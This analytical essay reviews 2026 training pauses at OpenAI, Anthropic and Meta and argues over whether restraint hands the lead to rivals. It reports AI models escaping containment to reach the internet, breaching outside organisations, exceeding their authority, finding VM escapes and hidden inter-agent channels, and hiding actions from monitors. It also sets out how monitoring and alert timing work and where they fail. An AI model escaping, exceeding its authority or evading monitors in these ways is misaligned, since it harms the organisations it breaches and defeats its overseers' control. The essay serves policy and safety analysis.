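Anthropic had similar trouble that month. It halted external evaluations of its models' hacking skills from 23 July, and a week later it disclosed that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic (2026) said it had also paused its riskier RL environments (simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks) for several weeks. This stopped some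 training, again because of containment. Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for hacking, so the policy probably required neither step.

### What OpenAI changed over the summer

OpenAI's new requirements of 18 August were mostly about isolation. Software that runs code written by a model now needs a stronger sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the code can reach. OpenAI also redesigned its networks so that one compromised program could not by itself open a path to the internet or to other internal networks. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced standing permissions, and began using its own models to simulate attacks on these barriers.

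OpenAI also greatly extended its monitoring. It admitted that it had previously focused on internal deployments and frontier RL runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. The new monitoring system became compulsory for all RL training and evaluation with tools if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute and examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who should pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

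In the worst case, about an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and a pause. That might be quick enough to interrupt a long hacking attempt, but a model could send out a great deal of data in that hour. A fast data-centre connection can carry about 560 megabytes a second, enough to send 2 terabytes, the illustrative size used earlier for a set of weights, within the hour. Monitoring alone therefore can't reliably stop a model from copying its own weights to an outside computer. A hardware cap on outbound data would help much more.

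OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the inference being monitored (running a model rather than adjusting its weights). This is less than 20 per cent of all the company's computing. If monitored inference made up a third of the total, for example, monitoring would add about 7 per cent. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the security work, but gave no monetary figure.

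The company also improved the systems that score a model's behaviour during training, so that they would catch more unsafe actions, and trained models to be more honest about what they had done. These measures are for alignment (making a model behave as its developer intends), not weight security.

In its accounts in August and on 1 September, OpenAI did not mention any outside organisation approving a restart. On 18 August the company said only that it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed. OpenAI itself decided that training was unsafe, chose the remedy and judged when it was good enough.

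### Astra and the stronger weight protections

OpenAI came closest to a pause over weight theft in 2026 on 7 August, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It introduced stricter controls for its more capable models and paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet them. The controls included stronger protection and encryption of model weights, isolated test environments and restricted network access.

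Read literally, this means that OpenAI would have paused an experiment whose copy of the weights lacked the new protection, even if the model could not reach the internet. That would be restraint for the sake of weight security, although it would apply to work on an existing model. But the company never said it had paused any particular activity for this reason. In every case, the missing control might have been a sandbox or a network restriction instead.

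OpenAI's later explanations make weight theft look like a minor concern. On 18 August the company described its security measures as ones that "limit what AI systems can access or affect", which is a definition of containment. On 1 September it named two ways a model like Astra could cause severe harm: malicious people might use it, or the model might take unauthorised actions by itself.

The safeguards that OpenAI described under the first heading would not stop a thief, although theft could belong there because a thief is also a malicious user. These safeguards are mainly refusals, classifiers that check requests, and account monitoring. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its hacking safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a considerable improvement, but it applies only when customers rent access to the model.

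The pause affected training. On 18 August some Astra training and evaluations met the new requirements, but OpenAI said a significant number of workloads remained paused until it could move them to more secure environments. It moved safety and alignment work first. The pause therefore lasted at least 11 days for some work. OpenAI did not say how many runs the pause affected or how much progress was lost.

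OpenAI also delayed the launch of Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release. Axios said this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing progress on one of its own models because of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI began rolling out the model on 3 September, as it announced in *GPT-6 Astra*. The original launch date is not public, so the length of the delay is unknown.

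It is less clear whether a rule required the pause. Fortune points out that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level, but on 7 August the company had concluded only that it could not rule that level out. OpenAI therefore acted earlier than the rule's wording required, but it stopped only the activities that failed the new controls, while the rule requires a halt to further development.

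### The run that waited until 28 August

OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold after the two-week pause ended. It first carried out smaller training runs and evaluations to see how the models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked. It restarted the large run on 28 August. OpenAI said that the restart followed new safety and security requirements for the training environment, and that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

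The run would have trained future versions of Astra, so the hold resembles the looser version of the principle, which restricts only more capable successors. Unlike a launch delay, it postponed the creation of more dangerous weights. But OpenAI was waiting for a safer training environment and better evidence of alignment. Nothing in the company's account suggests that it would have kept the run on hold if that environment had been vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service.

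Four days after the restart, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model. The framework required a halt at that level, but OpenAI announced no new one. It said Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release.

This sequence may be consistent with the rule, since OpenAI had spent more than three weeks strengthening its controls. But OpenAI began its pauses before the model had formally reached the threshold, and resumed its largest run before announcing that the model had done so. An outsider could not have used the framework to predict either date. The framework may still have helped by making staff look for Critical ability and giving them a reason to prepare for it.

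### The escape of 20 September

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model in training used a configuration error to get out of its offline environment and gain limited access to the internet. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's account. OpenAI had by then removed live internet access for all frontier models during training and replaced it with an "offline world", a stored copy of part of the web in which models could practise browsing and using applications.

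OpenAI paused frontier training again over containment concerns and resumed on 1 October. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, IT之家's Chinese report on the company's November post, the pause lasted 11 days and covered both training and evaluation of the most capable models. OpenAI's statement cites no rule that required the pause. A run affected by both this pause and the two-week pause in the summer would have lost 25 days.

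The escape is strong evidence that the checks before the August restart were inadequate. OpenAI had set new requirements and concluded that it could meet them, but had to stop again within a month. In its favour, OpenAI noticed the escape, published an account, and stopped far more than the one run when it could have fixed the configuration error and carried on.

Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents, powered by the models most skilled at hacking, search its research environments for weaknesses. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, ways to escape the virtual machines meant to confine them, and a hidden channel for passing messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI used these findings to strengthen its defences.

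One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. OpenAI's containment therefore depended partly on the security of outside software, and other AI developers probably face the same difficulty.

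OpenAI reported that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. There may still be routes that are difficult to exploit or that the monitors would notice. OpenAI's standard is reasonable if the monitoring works and staff can act on it quickly. IT之家 reports that OpenAI built a "Control Room" that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. That makes stopping them much faster, but somebody still has to notice the problem and give the order.

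Using AI agents to test a system for containing AI agents also has a drawback. The agents can try far more attacks than people could, and their successes are easy to verify, but their failures are less informative because a misbehaving model might not report a weakness it found. OpenAI's decision to monitor the agents reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

The most important change may be that OpenAI now includes extensive simulated attacks in its safety cases, the written arguments it uses to decide whether frontier training and evaluation can go ahead securely. This makes training conditional on security, as the principle of restraint would. But OpenAI has described such a condition only for containment, and has not said that it would refuse to start a run if a simulated thief managed to copy the weights.

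### What outside reviewers found

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reported on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times reports that agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards on systems in regular use. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

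The two groups' findings show that outsiders could find weaknesses the company had missed. The weakness in monitoring was especially serious because OpenAI relies on its monitors to catch a model that gets past the other barriers. The groups did this work in a pilot review earlier in 2026, so their findings do not show that the environment was unsafe when training resumed on 1 October. However, OpenAI's assurance leaves open whether it had fixed any flaws that did not affect production safeguards.

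METR and Redwood were reviewing OpenAI's safeguards, but there is no public sign that they had the power to delay a restart. OpenAI itself decides whether its protections are sufficient. It says that its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The committee is somewhat independent of the staff who want to train the model, but its members still serve the organisation that wants the model.

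By late October OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. That number suggests the break-in at Hugging Face was not an isolated lapse, and it makes the company's decision to rebuild its research systems look proportionate. It does not measure how much damage the agents did, since some incidents may have been trivial.

### Releases that OpenAI and Meta held back

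OpenAI also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra, Reuters reported on 28 September (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. On 18 November, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

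This was a launch delay caused by a problem with alignment. It had lasted at least seven weeks by the time OpenAI confirmed it, and OpenAI has not said what it cost. It is unclear whether the safety reviews OpenAI now requires between stages were in force when it made the decision.

The delay protected customers and the people whose systems the model might have interfered with. A thief could still have taken the model, which was probably more capable than Astra and less likely to stay within the limits on its authority.

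Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited a delay at his own company in mid-September. ETV Bharat (2026) reported it in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Zuckerberg mentioned security as well as safety, and "security" here could mean either weight security or containment.

In early August, Meta disclosed that a model in development had reached the internet and hacked another organisation's system because an independent testing company had misconfigured the test (*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026, a news report carried by the Office of Rep. Lieu). The incident gave Meta some reason to worry about containment, but it may have delayed Muse for an unrelated reason.

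### Anthropic's next model

Anthropic's six-week delay to its next frontier model was closer to the principle than any of these pauses. The delay moved the start of pretraining from November to January. Amodei announced it on 30 November in a sequel to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), his September essay calling for slower improvement in AI capabilities. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reported the delay.

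*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Amodei's reason for the delay, which was that Anthropic wanted time to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". Weight security was therefore an explicit reason for delaying a model that Anthropic had not yet trained.

Anthropic also described changes that would make theft harder. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. It plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets, and it is replacing some outside software with its own, partly with Claude's help. RAND recommends similar self-reliance for SL5, but this measure alone is far from enough to put Anthropic at that level.

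Mathur also reports that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that the scale was typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. The count does not measure how serious the issues were, and most may have been minor. But an intruder needs only a few serious flaws, and the issues were present while Anthropic was already guarding models as capable as Mythos 5.

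The delay set Anthropic back more than six weeks, which Amodei considered substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to work on alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Many came from the RL, pretraining and inference teams, which left fewer people working to make its models more capable.

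Scripps News reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models both internally and commercially. Models already on sale stayed available. He published the essay only 11 days after the company listed on the stock market, so Anthropic was accepting these costs when it had new shareholders to answer to.

Anthropic is introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on later ones. The company held a 24-hour review before staff could use Mythos Preview widely. The longer wait should give it more time to notice bad behaviour. The wait is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human intervention, but a newly trained model is still worth stealing during those 14 days.

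The delay may not be a full application of the principle, because Anthropic has not said that its existing protections were too weak for the new model, and some of the delay may have been for alignment alone. The lack of an incident behind the delay is consistent with the principle, since restraint is meant to come before a theft.

The larger problem is that Anthropic announced a length of time rather than a level of security. Under the strict principle, a developer starts training when its security is good enough, whether that takes six weeks or two years. Anthropic has not publicly said which attackers it must be able to stop before January, or that it will wait longer if it can't stop them. The words "at least" allow for an extension but don't promise one. Since SL4 and SL5 require specialised hardware and extensive physical protection, six extra weeks would mostly help the company finish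 work that was already well advanced.

The value of those weeks depends on when the new protections would otherwise have been ready. Suppose that without the delay they would have arrived six weeks after the model became worth stealing. At the illustrative hazards used earlier, the chance of theft in those six weeks would be about 4.1 per cent under the weaker security and 0.7 per cent under the stronger, so the delay would have removed about 3.4 percentage points of risk. But pretraining a frontier model can take months, so the protections might have been ready before the model became worth stealing even without the delay. In that case, the delay would not have helped prevent theft.

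No existing rule seems to have required the delay. Outside the two situations described earlier, Anthropic's scaling policy commits it only to "strongly consider" pausing. Amodei presented the step as voluntary and wrote that the company hopes to formalise such steps over time. If it did so by specifying the security each new model needs before pretraining, it would restore much of what it removed from its policy in February.

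It is unclear who will check the protections before January. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders who examine a company's practices from within. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that these evaluators are not getting the full employee-like access that the companies promised, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. He has a point, but some of the restrictions may be justified. Giving an evaluator full access can slightly weaken weight security, because a spy might steal from the evaluator.

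### Whether any pause rested on weight theft

Anthropic's delay of pretraining is the only case in which a company publicly gave the protection of its weights as a reason for not starting a training run, and it was one of two reasons. OpenAI's pause of 7 August is the next closest case, because the controls required for its work on Astra included stronger weight protection. The other training pauses would probably have happened even if model weights were impossible to steal, since a model can break into another company's systems without anyone copying its weights.

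The companies' changes support this reading. OpenAI restarted its largest run after improving isolation, monitoring and alignment, and it resumed training on 1 October after looking for ways its models could escape. Anthropic's restricted clusters are the clearest example of a change meant to prevent theft.

OpenAI has probably made theft harder too by cutting its entire training cluster off from the internet. An intruder already inside the network could also have used some of the flaws that OpenAI's agents found. These benefits were side effects, and they protect less against an employee with legitimate access. They also don't show what OpenAI would do if its containment were sound but its protection against theft were not.

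The companies may go on pausing mainly for reasons other than security. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits that would depend on how well people can understand and monitor AI behaviour, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. A developer could meet those limits and still have its weights stolen.

The table lists the cases in order. "None cited" means that the company's public explanation did not name a rule requiring the step.

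| Case | What stopped | Main concern | Rule written in advance | Length and reported cost | Change or check before restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research clusters (July) | Model use in runs that could execute code or reach the internet; probably some RL | Containment | None cited | Resumed in stages; "great cost and delays" from the wider security work | Stronger isolation; OpenAI judged each workload |
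| Anthropic's evaluations and RL environments (from 23 July) | External hacking evaluations; riskier RL environments | Containment | No hacking threshold in its scaling policy | Several weeks for the RL environments | Unclear |
| OpenAI's RL on models intended for deployment (July to August) | Training | Containment and alignment | None cited | Two weeks; monitoring costs about 20% of the inference computing monitored | Isolation, monitoring and alignment work; no outside approval mentioned |
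| OpenAI's work on Astra (7 August) | Activities that failed new controls, including some training | Misuse and containment, with weight security among the controls | Halt required only once a model reaches Critical | At least 11 days for some work | Move to more secure environments |
| OpenAI's largest RL run (until 28 August) | Training of future Astra versions | Containment and alignment | None cited | Longer than the two-week pause; start date not given | Smaller runs and OpenAI's own evaluations |
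| Meta's Muse (by September) | Launch | Safety and security, not further specified | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI's most capable models (20 September) | Training and evaluation | Containment | None cited | 11 days | Simulated attacks by OpenAI's own agents |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (reported 28 September) | Release | Alignment | Unclear; OpenAI cites its safety standards | At least seven weeks | Still held back on 18 November |
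| Anthropic's next model (November) | Start of pretraining | Weight security and alignment | None cited | At least six weeks; more than 100 further staff moved | Restricted clusters; no required security level announced |
| Anthropic's new advanced models (reported 30 November) | General release | Safety and security keeping pace with development | None cited | "Costly delays"; length not given | Not announced |

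## The objection that restraint hands the lead to less careful developers

The main objection to restraint is that it binds only the developer that practises it. When OpenAI and Anthropic held back training in 2026, nothing obliged their rivals to do the same. If a rival builds the same capability a few months later with weaker security, an adversary can steal it from the rival, and the careful developer has given up its lead for very little benefit.

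### The case against stopping alone

Suppose thieves would have a 6 per cent chance of stealing a new model from a careful developer and a 30 per cent chance of stealing an equivalent one from its nearest rival. If the careful developer waits and the rival doesn't, the first model with the new capability will be the rival's, which is easier to steal.

The careful developer also gets weaker while it waits. Customers move to competitors' better models, and the developer loses the revenue that pays for chips and researchers. Governments and other companies listen less to a developer that has fallen behind, so it loses influence over the standards that might have restrained every developer.

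Anthropic gave this argument as the reason for rewriting its scaling policy in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while poorly protected rivals went ahead, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. This is a collective-action problem because every developer might prefer that they all wait, but each does worse by waiting alone.

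The two reviewers who assessed the new policy for GovAI agreed that the problem is real, but thought that an actual pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious, and might have spurred others to solve the problem. The objection does not account for this because it rests on the assumption that rivals and governments would not change their behaviour in response.

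Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also applied the argument to countries. In September 2026 he wrote that declining to build AI might simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". In November he opposed a pause, citing the benefits of AI, his belief that companies can build it safely, and the need to stop authoritarian states from building it first.

American officials make the argument about China more bluntly. President Trump said in September, "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, cites Reuters reports of similar remarks by two other officials. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China. Treasury Secretary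 Scott Bessent said AI companies should answer for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important.

These officials disagree about the size of the American lead. Trump said that the country was "leading China by a lot", as *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, put the lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", in a remark quoted by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that researches careers and global risks. Sacks's premise supports the objection much better than Trump's, because a country that leads by a lot can lose a few weeks and still be ahead. Amodei himself argues that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, according to Mowshowitz, who agrees with him.

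### The company's lead and the country's lead

The argument about China is stronger against a national slowdown than against a pause by one company. Suppose the best American developer is six months ahead of the best Chinese one, and the second-best American developer is five months ahead. If the leader stops for three months, it falls behind its American rival, but the country's lead shrinks only from six months to five.

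Sacks seems to accept this. He opposed the industry's call for a coordinated slowdown, but The Straits Times reports that he told AI companies he would support their decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, and that they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also noted that a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack could face enormous liability, so it might have selfish reasons to wait. On this view, national rivalry doesn't excuse a company from restraint, though it is easy for an outsider to recommend a sacrifice that would benefit the company's competitors.

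One company's pause also does little to protect the country from theft if the second-best developer has weak security. A Chinese intelligence service that couldn't get the best American model would probably steal one a month older.

### The reply that a rival can steal a lead

One reply to this objection is that a developer has no real lead if rivals can steal its model. Training more capable models without adequate security may help those rivals more than anyone else.

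This reply is most convincing if the rival is trying to steal. In written testimony to the House committee on China in April 2026, Mahmood said that Chinese AI companies and state-backed operatives were using increasingly aggressive methods to steal American technology. He argued that these companies know they lack the capital markets, foreign talent and chips to compete directly. If he is right about their motives, they have more reason to steal from American developers the further ahead those developers get. However, theft of model weights is only one of several methods his account covers.

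According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wants any slowdown to come with stronger protection against model theft, limits on unauthorised distillation and restrictions on chip sales to China, so that China doesn't overtake the United States and its allies.

### Expected lead with and without a pause

Both the objection and the reply concern how much of its lead a developer can expect to keep, so a simple model can compare them. Let L be the lead in months and d the length of the pause. Let p be the probability that a rival steals the model if the developer doesn't pause, and q the lower probability if it pauses to upgrade its security. If a theft wipes out the whole lead, the expected lead is

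(1 − p)L without a pause, and

(1 − q)(L − d) with one.

The pause therefore preserves more of the lead only if

d < L(p − q)/(1 − q).

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the lead is six months and the upgrade cuts the chance of theft from 30 per cent to 6 per cent. Pausing for the upgrade then increases the expected lead only if the pause is shorter than about a month and a half, or a quarter of the lead. The expected lead is 4.2 months without a pause, 4.7 months with a one-month pause, and 2.8 months with a three-month pause. The three-month pause would increase the expected lead only if the chance of theft without it were above about 53 per cent.

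The reply therefore holds for short pauses but not long ones, at least on these numbers, and it weakens as the race gets closer. In the model, a six-week pause like Anthropic's would just about be worthwhile for a developer with a six-month lead. A developer with a three-month lead could justify pausing for only about 23 days, and Lotz quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

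The comparison also makes pausing look better than it should, because the alternative it uses is never improving security. A developer can usually upgrade security while it trains. The AI model is then exposed until the upgrade is finished, but the developer loses no time. The last two rows of the table show this over a year, using the earlier monthly risks of 3 per cent before an upgrade and 0.5 per cent after it.

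| What the developer does | Chance of theft | Lead if nobody steals the model | Expected lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains now and never upgrades | 30% | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| Pauses for one month to upgrade | 6% | 5 months | 4.7 months |
| Pauses for three months to upgrade | 6% | 3 months | 2.8 months |
| Trains now and finishes a one-month upgrade meanwhile | 8% | 6 months | 5.5 months |
| Trains now and finishes a three-month upgrade meanwhile | 13% | 6 months | 5.2 months |

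On these figures, upgrading during training is better than pausing by a wide margin. A one-month pause uses up a sixth of a six-month lead, so pausing would be better only if the chance of theft in that month were roughly 17 per cent or more. The risk might be that high if the developer had just found an intruder in its network, but that seems unlikely in an ordinary month.

The assumption that a theft wipes out the whole lead also favours the pause. A rival that steals the model halfway through the six months has still been behind for three months. If the average theft removes half the lead, the expected lead is 5.1 months without a pause and about 4.9 with a one-month pause, so even the short pause slightly reduces the expected lead.

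If preserving a lead were the only reason for restraint, developers should rarely pause and should instead keep training while improving their security as fast as they can.

### Who steals the model

The p in the model should count only thefts that help a rival catch up. A criminal gang that steals an AI model and uses it for extortion doesn't shorten the developer's lead. American competitors are unlikely to steal it, so theft hardly affects an American developer's lead over them, but a pause reduces that lead immediately.

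In the earlier example, criminals and disgruntled employees accounted for 2.5 percentage points of the 3 per cent monthly risk, and foreign intelligence services for 0.5. If the intelligence services are the only thieves who would pass the model to a rival, the chance of losing the lead to theft within a year is about 6 per cent, and the expected lead without a pause is 5.6 months. An upgrade that stops everyone except those services leaves this risk unchanged, so a developer that paused for a month to install it would reduce its expected lead to 4.7 months. A developer that uses the danger from China to justify a pause should therefore show that its new security would stop a Chinese intelligence service.

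A gang that stole a model might publish it or sell it to a state, which could help a rival catch up. But most of the harm from such thieves would have nothing to do with who leads. According to Ding and Anderson, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. The hackers didn't need to steal the model, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but the case shows that criminals will use a capable model once they have one.

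The model can include this harm if the harm is measured in months of lead. Compared with never upgrading, a three-month pause reduces the expected lead by about 1.4 months and the chance of theft by 24 percentage points. The pause is worthwhile if a theft would do additional harm at least as bad as losing about six months of lead. When the alternative is upgrading during training, the pause gives up more lead and lowers the chance of theft by less, so the additional harm would have to be at least as bad as losing about three years of lead.

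Theft of a model that is somewhat better than its rivals at writing software would probably not do much harm, but theft of one that could help a small group start a pandemic easily could. In the second case, a developer that worried mainly about its lead would be worrying about the wrong thing. People who defend restraint by replying that a rival can steal a lead are arguing on the critics' terms, and they make the case for restraint look weaker than it is.

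### Whether a pause buys the security

In the model, the developer has finished the upgrade when the pause ends. This is realistic only for some kinds of security. If SL4 takes two years to build and the developer is six months ahead, the lead will be gone long before the work is finished. A short pause can be long enough to repair software, change networks or complete the last stage of a longer programme.

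OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026 shows how much a short pause can do. In a statement reproduced in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the company said its agents had found weaknesses that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI tightened its software and network restrictions to contain its models, but the changes probably also made theft somewhat harder, because a human intruder needs to move between systems too.

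It is much harder to say how far the risk fell, because OpenAI hasn't published anything like a value for q. A developer can also end a pause believing its security is much better than it is, as OpenAI did when it restarted in August. In the model, the developer then loses d months while q stays close to p.

A pause may speed up security work by freeing engineers and computers from training. Anthropic moved more than 100 people to alignment, security and monitoring around the time of its delay. But a developer can reassign staff without stopping every training run, and a company that is short of vetted guards or redesigned chips will not get them sooner by pausing. A pause to protect weights therefore makes most sense near the end of a security programme, when little work remains and the developer can say exactly what it is waiting for.

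### What a developer needs its lead for

Measuring what a developer loses by pausing in months of lead assumes that being ahead is valuable in itself. A developer doesn't necessarily need to be first to have the revenue, safety research or influence mentioned in the objection.

Amodei hopes to influence other companies through a "race to the top", in which they copy Anthropic's responsible practices to attract staff and customers. He says this works better when Anthropic is ahead, but concedes in a footnote that it still works to some extent when Anthropic is behind. Mowshowitz takes this as an argument against racing, since Anthropic could exert some of the same pressure from second place without pushing everyone to build more powerful models. He also considers the standards Anthropic is promoting woefully inadequate. Amodei acknowledges the tension that leading accelerates the whole field.

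The claim about safety research is weaker than it was in 2023, when Anthropic argued that such research needed large models. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because models were then too simple to teach researchers much about alignment. If today's models offer that much material, a developer that paused for three months would have plenty to study. The objection would still hold for a long pause, because new models may misbehave in ways that older ones never did.

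The objection's best support is financial. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* points out that each new capability can help a company justify its next funding round, infrastructure spending or stock market listing. Investors also react when a company falls behind. According to Mint's *How OpenAI lost its AI crown*, some of OpenAI's largest investors hedged by investing in Anthropic.

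But OpenAI had not lost its position because of a pause. Mint traces the loss to an earlier misreading of the market. Altman had bet on ChatGPT subscriptions, while Anthropic's Claude Code showed that selling tools to software developers and their employers was the bigger opportunity. Anthropic's revenue growth and valuation then passed OpenAI's. Anthropic had held back its first Claude in 2022 and, in Amodei's view, had probably lost the lead in consumer AI as a result. Its recovery is only one case, and it involved a delayed release rather than a training pause, but it shows that falling behind is not always permanent and that a few months' delay can matter less than choosing the right product.

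### How far behind China's developers are

The best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours, which cites results from dozens of tests. This gap is close to the lower end of Sacks's range and to the six months used in the model. But it is an average, and the gap could differ greatly between abilities. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks after about five months, and the gap in biology might be longer or shorter.

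The gap may also be closing. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Chinese start-ups made significant progress in catching up with the American leaders in summer 2026, with models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the national security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. An American developer that paused would therefore have several pursuers, and mistakes by one or two of them would do little to protect its lead.

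The gap between American and Chinese developers is smaller than computing power alone would predict. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that this should put Chinese developers about 13 months behind. It attributes most of the difference between that figure and the actual gap to distillation. IFP estimated that distillation closes about half the gap, which is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

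If those estimates are right, distillation shortens the American lead by about six months, twice as much as a three-month pause would. Stopping it completely is probably impossible, but halving its effect would make up for the pause.

A follower that learns by copying may also slow down when the leader stops. If half of a rival's progress depends on copying the paused developer's newest models, the three-month pause shortens the lead by only a month and a half, and the expected lead is 4.2 months, the same as without a pause. This may overstate the slowdown, because the rival can copy other American companies and keep learning from the paused developer's existing model until it catches up. But the simple model treats every month of a rival's progress as equally easy, when catching up is easier than overtaking. Mowshowitz is also sceptical that China would push the frontier much further by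 itself if American developers stopped.

Chips probably matter more than either. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally and smuggle others, but they mostly rent time on them in data centres abroad, which American rules allow.

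80,000 Hours therefore accuses some of the most vocal advocates of the race of inconsistency. Sacks said that every month counted, but he also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has warned that China is "nanoseconds behind" while arguing for more sales there. The race argument could still be right, and Huang's stated reason, that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, may be sincere. But a government is not treating the lead as its first priority if it rejects a six-week pause because of China while letting Chinese companies rent the best American chips.

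### What rivals did during OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026 come closest to testing whether rivals carry on when one developer pauses. Some clearly did, including Z.ai, which published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, while OpenAI's largest planned run was on hold or had only just restarted. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's pace, but a month later Meta's chief executive said the company had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

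Other developers kept working, but this isn't evidence that they exploited the pauses. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.3 before OpenAI announced anything. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks at about the same time because of its own containment failures. When two leaders pause for similar reasons, neither falls far behind the other, though everyone else gains time on both.

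The pauses did not keep OpenAI from the frontier in hacking. It began rolling out Astra, which it rated Critical, on 3 September, six days after restarting the large run. But Astra is a poor measure of how far the pauses set OpenAI back, because the model already existed by 7 August and the run that OpenAI held back was meant for later versions, where any setback would show up. OpenAI has since shelved one of those versions, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authority, so it will be hard to separate the effect of the pauses from the effect of that problem.

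### Chinese developers' cuts to hacking ability

The objection assumes that less careful rivals will build whatever the careful developer gives up. In autumn 2026 several Chinese developers deliberately made their models worse at attacking computer systems, which is some evidence against that assumption.

Moonshot gave the most detail when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. It said it had removed hacking-related data from the training material and the RL environments while keeping general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 per cent, and a similar version without these measures scored 90.5, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Nobody outside the company had verified the results. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, so Moonshot slowed the growth of the ability but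 did not reverse it.

Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba instead withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model. Before publishing GLM-5.3, Z.ai reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. That gave defenders some time, but anyone could still download a very capable hacking model. Moonshot's measure is the closest of these to restraint in training.

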